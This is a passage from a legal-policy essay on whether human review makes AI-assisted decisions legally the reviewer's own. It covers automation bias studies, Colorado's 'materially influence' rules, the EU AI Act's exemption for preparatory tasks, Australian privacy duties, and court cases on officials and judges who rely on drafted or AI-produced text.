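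### What reviewers do with a machine's answer

All these rules assume that a trained person will use the authority and information they have. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking, give reason to doubt this.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct grade.

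| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These doctors could see the X-ray and had the training and freedom to disagree, so they would have met most legal criteria for a meaningful review.

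Hiring experiments show a similar effect on bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations, controlling the quality of the CVs and varying the candidates' apparent race. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, people chose candidates of all races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one racial group, people favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Some followed the bias even when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. The participants were not professional recruiters with jobs to fill, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a real personnel department. The direction of the effect still matters for the law, because an employer that added such a reviewer would make its decisions look human while leaving most of the bias in place.

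Official records can show how often reviewers override a system. Job centres in Poland once used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). By contrast, the judge in the Wisconsin bail trial departed from about a quarter of the recommendations shown.

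An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing which recommendations were wrong. Suppose a system makes ten mistakes in 100 yes-or-no recommendations. An officer who accepts them all makes ten errors. An officer who overrides ten at random will on average correct one mistake and reverse nine correct recommendations, which leaves 18 errors. An officer who overrides only five, all of them mistakes, makes five errors. The second officer looks the most independent because they override the most, but they also make the most errors. A tribunal should therefore ask whether reviewers notice the mistakes, and departments can test this by planting known errors among the recommendations.

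Some reviewers do notice a system's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff at an American child welfare hotline who used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In a later study of child welfare screening, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. Staff reduced the gap to 9%.

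These workers had information of their own, including what the caller had told them. That probably explains much of the difference from the hiring experiment, in which the recommendation was almost the only thing that distinguished equally qualified candidates. But a lack of independent information does not explain the radiologists' results, since they could see the X-rays. Such information seems necessary but not sufficient for a good review.

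One promising safeguard is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people stop and think, including a delay before the AI's answer appeared. Taken together, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing the AI's explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a department that chose its software by staff satisfaction might reject them.

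Deciding first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether the AI was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Deciding first protects the reviewer's independence, but whether it improves accuracy depends on how good the reviewer is compared with the system.

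### Rubber stamps and crumple zones

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a process quasi-automated if it is fully automatic except that people rubber-stamp the results. His examples are self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger records, and the moderation of social media posts. He argues that the law tends to regulate either human decisions or machine decisions. Adding a person who controls very little may therefore stop the rules on automated decisions from applying, which lets the organisation keep the speed of automation without the legal duties.

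*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame when something goes wrong, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of its cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, but a light in the control room had led them to believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open. The benefits officer is in a similar position, having drawn a reasonable conclusion from a summary that left out the decisive fact.

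Strict standards of review can address both problems. Suppose the law treats a refusal as automated unless the reviewer had the authority, training, time and information to reach a different result, and used them. The department would then gain nothing by hiring someone to click "approve", because its duties would stay the same. It also couldn't present the refusal as an officer's mistake, because the law would no longer treat that person as the decision-maker. The Amsterdam ruling worked this way for the three Uber drivers, since the company's symbolic reviews did not stop its decisions from counting as automated.

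This reply is convincing for officers who only click, but less convincing for the mammography study, where the reviewers had the means to disagree and mostly tried to do a good job. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He warns that requiring human oversight can make faulty systems seem acceptable, and he wants agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before they rely on it. The child welfare studies show that his conclusion doesn't hold everywhere, but they support his demand for evidence, because nobody could have known without testing that the hotline staff would spot the faulty scores.

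Records can also put the blame on the wrong party. If the only record is a ticked box marked "I have considered all the evidence", it protects the department and exposes the officer to blame, whereas a log showing that the officer spent 40 seconds on a claim and never opened the file is evidence that the department's process failed. The ICO's request for a record of human involvement would be more useful if it specified what to record, such as which documents the officer opened and for how long.

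### Where the summary, the draft and the selection fall

The table applies these rules to the seven versions of the disability refusal. It uses the European and British tests because California's privacy rules do not cover government departments.

| What the system did | Is the refusal solely automated? |
|---|---|
| Refused the claim automatically | Yes |
| Recommended refusal, and the officer agreed | Only if the officer's review was a token one |
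| Gave a high risk score, and the officer refused | Only if the review was a token one, or perhaps if officers almost always follow the score |
| Left the doctor's letter out of the summary | Probably not |
| Drafted the refusal before the officer decided | Not if the officer considered the claim before sending it |
| Selected the claim for examination | No, because the officer examined it and found a ground |
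| Corrected the spelling | No |

The officer read the one-page summary, thought about it and reached a conclusion the software had not proposed. The officer also had full authority to allow the claim. The department could argue that this satisfies the first four of the ICO's criteria. The fifth, which concerns "the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based", is ambiguous. If the decision was based on the summary, the officer took all the relevant data into account by reading it. A claimant's lawyer could reply that the relevant data must include the medical evidence in the file.

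The lawyer's reading is the better one, because otherwise a department could make any review adequate by giving the reviewer less to read. Under that reading, an officer who saw only the summary would fail the test, just as a lender's employee in the same position would fail California's second requirement. But an officer who also skimmed the file and missed the letter, because the summary gave no reason to look for it, would probably pass both tests. Outside data protection law, a public official's separate duty to make adequate inquiries may still provide a remedy.

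SCHUFA is hard to apply to software that summarises claims for an officer. The judges could call the credit score a decision because a low score led to refusal almost automatically. A summary contains no such score, and officers may allow half the claims they read in summary and refuse the rest, so the software's output doesn't lead to a fixed result.

The draft is harder to classify because the file may not show how the officer used it. If the officer sent it without thinking about the claim, the review was a token one and the rules apply. If the officer read the draft, found the reasons convincing and sent it, the process meets the ICO's requirement that review come before the decision takes effect. The experiments with opinionated writing assistants suggest that the draft may have influenced the officer's judgment, but the test for solely automated decisions does not take this into account.

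In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly been late, and the HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as a decision with meaningful human involvement. That is reasonable if the only question is who issued the warning, but the example does not consider whether the system monitors some employees more closely than others, or whether the manager checked that the clock was right. Similarly, a benefits officer can examine a claim conscientiously and find a sound ground for refusal, while a model sends far more claims from one group of people for examination.

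The selection could itself be a decision if it had serious effects. The ICO says that automatically freezing a bank account because of suspected fraud can be a significant decision. The same reasoning would apply if the department stopped a person's payments as soon as the model picked their case, before any officer had opened the file. A selection that only puts a claim into an officer's queue is unlikely to qualify.

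Claimants who fall outside these rules still have some protection. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public services, notes that other data protection and public sector rules often require transparency and human review. Newer laws in Colorado, the EU and Australia also cover some decisions that people make with AI's help. But the safeguards in the UK's Article 22C apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If software refused the claim automatically after giving the doctor's letter full weight, the department would have to tell the claimant, hear her representations, give her access to a human and let her contest the result. If an officer refused it conscientiously after reading a summary that left the letter out, Article 22C would require none of this.

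## How much influence must an AI output have before a law applies?

Article 22C does not protect that claimant, because an officer actually decided her case. Other laws depend on how much the machine contributed, so they can apply even when a competent person made the decision. Colorado, the EU and Australia all have thresholds of this kind, and Colorado's is the most detailed.

### Colorado's change of threshold

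In 2024 Colorado passed an act on AI in "consequential decisions", such as decisions about jobs, loans, housing and public benefits. It applied if an AI system was a "substantial factor" in the decision. According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, the system only had to assist the decision and be capable of altering it. This is a much weaker test than the phrase suggests in tort law, where it implies an important cause. The act also counted AI-generated content about a person if someone used it as a basis for the decision, which would probably have covered both the one-page summary and the draft refusal.

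The 2024 act never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The new act still starts broadly, with technology that uses personal data to produce output for making, guiding or assisting a decision about someone. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out, a tool need not decide anything by itself to fit this description. The act is narrower than it looks because the output must also "materially influence" the decision, which has two requirements:

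- **Factor:** the output is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor that someone uses in making the decision.
- **Outcome:** the output affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring, recommending, limiting the options or "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made".

Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

The outcome requirement mixes result and process. Affecting an outcome sounds like the but-for test, but an output can alter how someone makes a decision without changing the result. Suppose an officer refuses a claim because of both the file and the system's recommendation, and either alone would have been enough. The recommendation fails the but-for test, but the act lists recommending as a way to affect an outcome, so the better reading is that it counts, as it would under the NESS test. A department could still argue that the list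 only gives examples of how an output might affect a result, and that this recommendation did not.

Most of the duties apply once an output meets the threshold. The deployer must give advance notice that it uses the technology, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a human reconsider the case, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The proposed rules would also require the explanation to include the main reasons for the outcome, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*.

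A single threshold for notice, explanation and review is simpler to apply than three, but it gives businesses that dislike the cost of human review a reason to argue for a high threshold. That would also remove the notice requirement for decisions that fall below it, even though notice costs almost nothing.

Liability requires more than material influence. The act allows claims against developers and deployers under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws and divides liability between them according to each one's share of the fault. It also voids contract terms that protect either of them from paying for its own discriminatory acts. This partly addresses the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights' concern that developers pass liability on to deployers.

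### When is a factor trivial?

The act lets Colorado's Attorney General clarify "materially influence" through rules. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law set out two possible definitions of a trivial factor in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) and asked the public which to adopt. The table gives them descriptive names.

| | Trifling-impact standard | Substantial-factor standard |
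|---|---|---|
| When is an output trivial? | Only if its impact on the outcome was trifling, trivial or incidental | If it was not a substantial factor in the decision |
| What if other factors mattered more? | The output can still count | The output may not count if independent factors played a significantly larger role |
| What matters about the decider? | Whether they saw the output before deciding, saw the primary evidence and judged independently | Whether they analysed other information, understood the subject and had authority to decide |

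The proposed rules reused the phrase "substantial factor" for the higher of two thresholds, although in the 2024 act it had described a low one.

The standards can give different results when an AI output decided the case. Suppose an officer refuses a claim when the reasons against it reach ten points. The file supplies nine points and the system's risk score supplies one. Without the score the officer would have allowed the claim, so its impact was more than trifling. But the file contributed nine times as much, so the score might be trivial under the substantial-factor standard. A lawyer could reply that a factor that changes the outcome is substantial whatever its size. The proposed text does not settle this, because it compares only the sizes of the factors and does not address whether the output was decisive.

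Because influence is hard to prove, both versions include a presumption. They presume that an output materially influenced a decision if it limits the options, sets a threshold, or produces a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference, and if three further conditions hold:

- the output concerns the person whose case it is
- the decider reviewed it, or the deployer used it to screen the data that the decider saw
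- it is consistent with the outcome.

The deployer can rebut the presumption, and the versions differ most in what it must show to do so. Under the trifling-impact standard, it could show that the decider recorded a judgement before seeing the output, never viewed it, decided against it, or applied another documented and decisive rule, such as a minimum exam grade. Under the substantial-factor standard, it could show that the decider reviewed substantial other information, that the outcome was consistent with that information, and that the decider had the necessary authority and expertise. According to Byte Back (2026), a law blog, businesses would find the substantial-factor version easier to satisfy. Seyfarth, a law firm, notes that either version could require businesses to keep evidence of independent human judgement.

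A judgement recorded in advance shows what the officer thought without the machine, which is the information needed to separate influence from agreement. Authority, expertise and a look at the file show only that the officer could have reached a different result. The experienced radiologists in the mammography study had all three, and wrong suggestions still often misled them. A hospital could have used this evidence to rebut the presumption for many of their mistakes, although the suggestion had probably caused them. A law meant to measure the machine's influence ends up testing the quality of the human review if it accepts such evidence, much as California's rules do.

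### The rules as adopted

The Department of Law chose the substantial-factor standard for a revised draft on 6 October 2026, according to Crenshaw (2026), who commented on the draft for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. The Attorney General adopted rules on 19 November. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) confirms the adoption, but Staney (2026) reported on 3 December in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, that the rules were not yet final.

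Under the adopted text that Staney quotes, an output that scores, ranks or recommends a person triggers the presumption if the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision. In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. The employer cannot rebut the presumption if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

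The evidence that can rebut the presumption resembles the substantial-factor list from August, but it usefully adds that the employer can show the decider had "the time reasonably necessary" for the review. An officer with 40 seconds for a 60-page file may have full authority and years of experience, but their review would still be poor evidence of independent judgement. The rebuttal evidence can also include a decision that went against the output.

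A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against the 2024 act is one of two obstacles that may delay any test of these rules. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Attorney General Philip Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement on 27 April 2026. KPA's *Colorado Workplace Compliance News Resources* describes the suspension as a temporary restraining order and suggests that the new act overtook the dispute. But Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, still described enforcement as suspended in October, and Staney reports that a court order blocks it until two weeks after the judge rules. The new act could therefore take effect on 1 January before anyone can enforce it.

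The other obstacle is that only the Attorney General can enforce the act's disclosure and review duties, so the benefit claimant could not sue over a missing notice. If a violation can be fixed, the deployer usually has 60 days to fix it before the Attorney General acts. The Department has also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw objects that this statement does not bind the Department.

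### Agreement is not influence

The Chamber objected mainly to the October draft's condition that the output be "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption covers a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the machine on independent grounds, so the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* made the same point about the August proposals.

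A decision that agrees with an AI recommendation was not necessarily influenced by it. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the judge agreed with most recommendations even when they were hidden. If seeing a recommendation only ever drew the judge towards it, about 93% of the agreement with visible recommendations would have happened anyway.

Consistency also misses some influence. For example, an officer who would have awarded the higher rate of a disability benefit might compromise on the lower rate because the system recommended refusal. The award is not consistent with the recommendation, so the presumption does not apply, although the system cost the claimant money.

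But a presumption can be useful even if it is not right most of the time, because it determines who must produce evidence. The department knows what its officer read and when, while the claimant does not. For the same reason, the Amsterdam court made Uber prove what its reviewers did. A wrong presumption also has mild consequences, since a department that fails to rebut it must explain the system's role and offer a review but does not have to pay compensation. A department that wants to prove independence can easily do so by recording the officer's view before showing them the recommendation.

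The Chamber asked the Department to drop the consistency condition and make the decider's authority, understanding and independent review the operative standard. This would replace weak evidence of influence with evidence that is not about influence, and would put the reviewer's qualifications ahead of the result. It makes more sense to drop only the consistency condition. The presumption would then apply whenever the decider saw the output, and the deployer would have to prove that the decision went against it. The passages that Staney quotes from the adopted rules fit this arrangement, since they base the presumption on what the decider saw and list disagreement as rebuttal evidence.

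CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, called Colorado's threshold significantly lower than California's and asked for a further exemption, a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the act where "a human retains full decision authority", even if the person deciding consults the output. But nearly every officer has that authority on paper, even one who clicks "approve" several hundred times a day. The law firm Fisher Phillips, quoted by Staney, reads the adopted rules the other way and concludes that a human's final say does not by itself rebut the presumption in those rules.

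The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay urged the Department to strengthen the rules' consumer protections, and EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the hearing on 26 October. The best argument for a lower threshold is that a claimant cannot find out how much an output mattered until someone tells her it existed. If the deployer privately decides that the output was trivial and sends no notice, nobody outside the organisation has any reason to check.

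A low threshold also has drawbacks. If employers must send an explanation after every rejection in which someone glanced at a score, applicants may stop reading the explanations. Employers might also tell their managers to ignore useful tools, or to record invented reasons that make their decisions look independent. These are fair objections to applying the full set of duties at a low threshold, but weak objections to requiring only the public notice there.

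### Tools that only summarise or draft

The influence of an upstream contribution may never be measured, because the act excludes some tools outright. Its definition excludes a tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" so that people can review "administrative processing". It also excludes a list of ordinary technologies, including calculators and spell-checking. The spell-checking exclusion depends on the type of product, so even a checker that altered the evidence on a claim form would seem to be outside the act.

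A separate exclusion covers actions instead of tools. Using the technology to summarise, organise or present information for human review is not a consequential decision, provided that the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction or other inference that materially influences the outcome. This exclusion is safer because it depends on what the system does, so a deployer cannot rely on it if the system's "summary" contains such a recommendation.

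The tool exclusion may not cover every summarising tool, because the exclusion for actions would then be almost redundant. One reading that avoids this relies on the words "administrative processing". The tool exclusion would cover software that tidies paperwork, while a summary of the evidence on which someone will decide a claim would be excluded only if it met the conditions of the action exclusion. The phrase "used by an individual" might also matter, since a department that runs every file through the same software differs from an officer who chooses to use a tool. These arguments rest on the wording, and no court has ruled on them. The Department's August notice mostly repeats the tool exclusion and adds that the output of an excluded tool cannot count as material influence.

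That addition creates a conflict with the presumption, which covers output that the deployer uses to screen the data available to the decider. Leaving a doctor's letter out of a summary screens the data in the most literal way. Two products could do this with the same effect:

- One tool writes a one-page summary and leaves the letter out.
- Another scores each document for relevance and shows the officer only the ten highest, and the letter comes eleventh.

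In both cases the officer never sees the letter. The relevance score looks like a "score" that screens data, so the presumption might apply to it. The summary contains no visible score, so the tool exclusion probably exempts it from the act. A developer who wanted to avoid the act would therefore have reason to build a tool that produces summaries instead of scores.

The consistency condition is hard to apply even to the relevance score. A recommendation to refuse is consistent with a refusal, but a ranking of documents is neither consistent nor inconsistent with any outcome. The condition seems to assume an output that points to an answer, although a claimant could argue, with some justification, that a selection containing only unfavourable evidence is consistent with refusal.

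The Department's definition of "other inference" closes one gap by including any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. The department that renamed its recommendation a "case summary" would therefore have produced an inference, because the summary ended with a sentence about the medical evidence not supporting the claim. But a summary can also mislead by omission, without stating any opinion. Leaving out the letter, for example, might reflect an unstated judgement that it was unimportant.

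How the law treats the draft refusal depends on whether the officer decides before or after the software writes it. If the officer decides first and the software only writes the letter, the tool exclusion fits, and the act separately exempts the routine communication of decisions. If the software writes the refusal first, the draft already contains a conclusion that the claimant is not entitled to the benefit, and it would be strange to say that someone used the software "solely" to draft. All the conditions of the August presumption then hold, because the conclusion concerns the claimant, the officer reads it before deciding, and it matches the result. The department would then need to show that the officer reviewed the evidence independently.

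It is harder to argue that the act covers selection for examination. The department could call the selection routing. If the model looks for fraud, the act also exempts activities relating to fraud prevention technology, so the DWP's distinction between fraud investigations and accuracy reviews could determine whether the law applies. Even without an exemption, the department could answer that the officer examined the file and found a sound ground for refusing the claim. That would probably rebut the presumption, even though the claim would have succeeded if the model had not selected it.

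The table applies the August text to versions 4 to 6 of the refusal and includes the variants that change the answer. It assumes the department is a deployer under the act, which means a person doing business in Colorado.

| What the system did | Does an exclusion apply? | Does the presumption apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a neutral summary without the letter | Probably | No, if the exclusion applies |
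| Wrote a summary that called the evidence weak | Probably not | Yes |
| Scored the documents and hid the letter | Arguable | Arguable, because a relevance score points to no outcome |
| Drafted the refusal before the officer decided | Probably not | Yes |
| Drafted the letter after the officer decided | Yes | No |
| Selected the claim for examination | Yes, if for fraud prevention; otherwise arguable | Arguable, and easy to rebut |

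The exclusion is especially awkward because the claimant needs the human review that the act provides. The reviewer must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. Staney reports that under the adopted rules AI may not assist in the review. A reviewer who opened the file would find the letter. But the claimant can ask for a review only if the technology materially influenced the decision, and a neutral summary probably does not meet that test.

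The act excludes general-purpose chatbots that give consumers information in ordinary language, but only if nobody intends them for use in a consequential decision and their terms of use prohibit it. An officer who pasted a claimant's file into a public chatbot to help decide her claim would have that intention, so the exclusion should not protect the department merely because the chatbot's terms forbid such use.

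### The EU's exemption for preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same phrase as Colorado but applies it to systems instead of individual decisions. The Act lists high-risk uses of AI, which include evaluating whether people are eligible for public benefits and helping authorities to examine asylum applications. Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption is available if the developer intends the system to do at least one of the following:

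- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption.

This approach treats the versions of the benefit decision differently from Colorado's act. A risk score about the claimant is profiling, so the scoring system remains high-risk even if officers rarely follow the score. A selection model that uses personal characteristics to predict whose claims are likely to be wrong is also high-risk if its use is on the list. Polishing the language of a letter the officer has written improves completed work and qualifies for the exemption. Drafting the refusal before the officer decides does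 not qualify, because there is no completed human work to improve and a proposed refusal is more than preparation.

The summariser is again the difficult case. It resembles the file-handling tools that the Act's preamble gives as examples of preparatory tasks, including indexing, searching, processing text and translating documents. But the preamble also explains that a system does not materially influence a decision if it has no impact on the decision's substance, and a summary that hides the decisive medical evidence clearly has one. The summariser is exempt if performing a listed task is enough, but a summariser that officers read in place of the file should not be exempt if the system must also be harmless in practice. The exemption's purpose favours the stricter reading, because it is meant for systems that lack material influence.

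Developers make the initial assessment and must document it before selling the system. This avoids having to investigate what a particular officer read, but the classification depends on intended use, so a summariser is classified the same way whether officers use it as a reminder or as a substitute for the file. A developer might also be tempted to split one product into a "preparatory" summariser and a separate scoring tool. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover combined systems and narrow and preparatory tasks.

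The Act gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in certain harmful decisions based on its output. If the summariser is exempt from the high-risk classification, the claimant has no such right, even if the summary badly misrepresented her file.

### Australia's wider and weaker duty

Australia's threshold has no list of exempt tasks, and meeting it has a much smaller consequence. From 10 December 2026, organisations must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies under principle 1.7 of the Australian Privacy Principles, which bind federal agencies and many businesses. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related to making a decision", and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.

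The test is how closely the program's task relates to the decision. Nobody has to show that the program changed an outcome, or even that a particular officer read its output. A recommendation or a risk score would normally qualify, but a spell-checker would not. There is a good case for including a summary that officers read to decide a claim, because the program does part of the work of considering the evidence. The case is at least as good for a draft with reasons, if it arrives before the decision.

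The word "directly" makes it less certain that the law covers selection. An agency could argue that choosing a claim for examination is one step removed from refusing it, since the officer still has to find a ground for refusal. But if the agency checks only the claims that the model selects, the selection determines who faces any risk of refusal, and that seems close enough to the decision to belong in a privacy policy.

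The policy must state the kinds of personal information the programs use and the kinds of decisions involved. It must distinguish decisions that programs make alone from those in which they do something substantially and directly related to the decision. The duty does not require notifying each claimant or explaining what the program contributed to her case. A claimant who read the policy would learn that software helps prepare benefit decisions and could then ask for a copy of her summary, but she would still have to find the missing letter herself.

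## Is a decision still the official's own if AI researched or wrote it?

A claimant who finds that her doctor's letter is missing may not need a law about AI to challenge the decision. Courts have long had rules about how much officials and judges can rely on assistants, clerks and lawyers to prepare their decisions. These rules concern what the official did, so they can apply whether the AI produced a summary, a draft or a recommendation.

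### The one who decides must hear

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture signed an order limiting what agents could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents sued, alleging that the Secretary had not heard or read any of the evidence or read their written arguments, and knew about the case only from talking to his staff. An Assistant Secretary had listened to the oral arguments but did not make the decision.

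In *Morgan v United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court held that the agents had not received the "full hearing" the law entitled them to, if their allegations were true. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Hughes. The government argued that the power to set the charges belonged to the whole department, so one official could examine the evidence and another could decide. The Court disagreed, because judges treat an official's findings as conclusive only on the assumption that the official has weighed the evidence.

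Hughes allowed staff to gather the evidence and "competent subordinates" to sift and analyse it, as long as the Secretary then considered and appraised the evidence behind the order. By this standard, an officer could use an AI summary as a guide to the file but not as their only knowledge of it. Hughes did not specify how much of a long record the decider must read, so it is arguable whether an officer who skims the file alongside the summary has done enough.

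Hughes applied the rule to proceedings that resemble a trial, which he distinguished from ordinary administration. It therefore suits a tribunal hearing a benefit appeal better than the officer who first refuses the claim. The rule is also hard to enforce. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the US Supreme Court declared the livestock order void, but in 1941, later in the same dispute, it said that the Secretary should never have had to testify about how he had studied the record. Someone who suspects that an official ignored the evidence therefore usually needs documents to prove it.

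### When judges sign what a lawyer wrote

Judges sometimes ask the winning side to draft the detailed findings. In one case, Phyllis Anderson, the only woman among eight applicants to run a city's recreation programme, sued for sex discrimination. After a two-day trial, the judge issued a short memorandum explaining why she had won and asked her lawyers to expand on it. He let the city object at length before issuing a final version.

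The appeals court scrutinised these findings more closely because of how the judge had prepared them, and reversed the decision. The US Supreme Court restored Anderson's victory in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985). It criticised judges who copy a party's findings, but held that even findings adopted word for word are the trial court's own, and that an appeals court can overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. In Goffman's terms, the lawyers were the authors and the trial court was still the principal. The justices also saw good evidence that this judge had thought the case through, since the memorandum had set out the essential findings before the lawyers wrote their draft, the city had been able to respond, and the final text differed considerably from that draft.

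An officer who decides a benefit claim, tells the software why and then edits its letter resembles this judge, but an officer who starts from a finished refusal does not. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) collects cases that show the difference. In *Clifford v. Klein*, a judge in Maine asked the winning lawyer to write the findings but gave no indication of the reasons for the decision. The state's highest court sent the case back because the evidence was too complex for the lawyer to have guessed the judge's reasons.

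Editing a draft does not prove that the decision is the official's own either. In *Andre v. Bendix Corp.*, the trial judge copied about 54 of the 55 pages of one side's brief, including its typing errors, and made changes in some 94 places. The changes convinced the appeals court that the judge had read the brief, but it still considered the resulting findings inadequate. Likewise, an officer's corrections to an AI draft are evidence that the officer read it, but not that the officer weighed the claimant's evidence.

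Appeals courts are stricter about copied text in a judge's opinion, which explains the result, than in findings of fact. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County*, a federal appeals court refused to accept an opinion that was almost a copy of the winning side's proposed text. The court described opinions as "tangible proof to the litigants that the judge actively wrestled with their claims". A refusal letter has a similar purpose, so the claimant has reason to object if nobody in the department wrestled with her claim.

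The comparison with lawyers is imperfect. A lawyer's draft is openly partisan, and a fair judge lets the other side respond to it. An officer may be less wary of an AI draft because it has no declared side, and the claimant does not normally see it until it has become the decision.

British courts look for the same signs of independent thought. In *IG Markets v Crinion* (2013), the Court of Appeal called it "thoroughly bad practice" for a judge to build a judgment almost entirely from one side's closing submissions. It let the judgment stand because a careful reading showed that the judge had evaluated the main issues.

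In *Medpro Healthcare Limited & Anor v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), the Upper Tribunal reached the opposite conclusion. Medpro and Kalvinder Ruprai wanted to appeal late against tax penalties of more than £1 million. The first tribunal refused permission in a 122-paragraph decision that took almost all of its first 109 paragraphs from the two sides' written arguments without saying so. On each disputed point, the decision set out only the winning side's case. It mentioned Mr Ruprai's ill health but did not explain how much weight the tribunal gave it.

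The Upper Tribunal found the reasons inadequate. It added that an appeal must succeed when reasons are inadequate, even if the appeal judges think the result was right, because the parties are entitled to a reasoned decision on their own arguments. It did not object to the pasting itself, since a judge can use any tool, provided that a fair reading of the decision shows they have "brought their own independent judgment to bear". But the decision left out the losing side's arguments, much as the summary left out the doctor's letter, so the reader could not tell whether the judge had considered them.

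### Judges who said that they had used AI

Three weeks later, a tax judge relied on that principle. In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), which concerned 11 appeals worth about £15 million, Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal had to decide which documents the tax authority should hand over. He ordered a further search for most of them. At the end of his decision, he explained that he had used a private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat, available to judges, to summarise the parties' documents. He had treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate, and he had not used AI for legal research.

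McNall volunteered this, noting that judges do not generally have to describe their preparatory work. He said the case suited the tool because the parties had agreed to a decision without a hearing, their positions were entirely in writing, and he did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. Many disability claims do not meet the last condition, because the officer has to decide whether to believe the claimant's account of her own health.

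The decision does not reproduce the summaries, and an accurate summary can still leave something out. That risk was fairly small here because the parties had written the documents themselves. If McNall had missed an argument, the party who made it could have noticed that from the decision and appealed.

Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a bolder use of AI in judgment T-323 of 2024. A judge in Cartagena, deciding whether a health insurer should waive fees for an autistic child's treatment, had asked ChatGPT legal questions and included its answers in his ruling. The Constitutional Court held that he had not handed over the decision, because he had already reached it on legal grounds of his own. As with Anderson's judge, it mattered that the decision came before the text. The court also called for judges to be open about using AI and to verify its output, and asked the judiciary's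 governing council for guidelines.

### When nobody admits it

Most people who suspect that AI wrote a decision have no such disclosure to work from. In April 2025 John LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set aside an arbitration award in favour of the video game company Valve. He argued that the arbitrator, a private judge the parties had agreed to use, had handed his job to AI. According to *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, by the arbitration organisation SVAMC, the arbitrator issued the 29-page award over the Christmas holidays, 15 days after the final briefs. The petition alleged that he had spoken of using ChatGPT for writing and wanted to finish before a trip.

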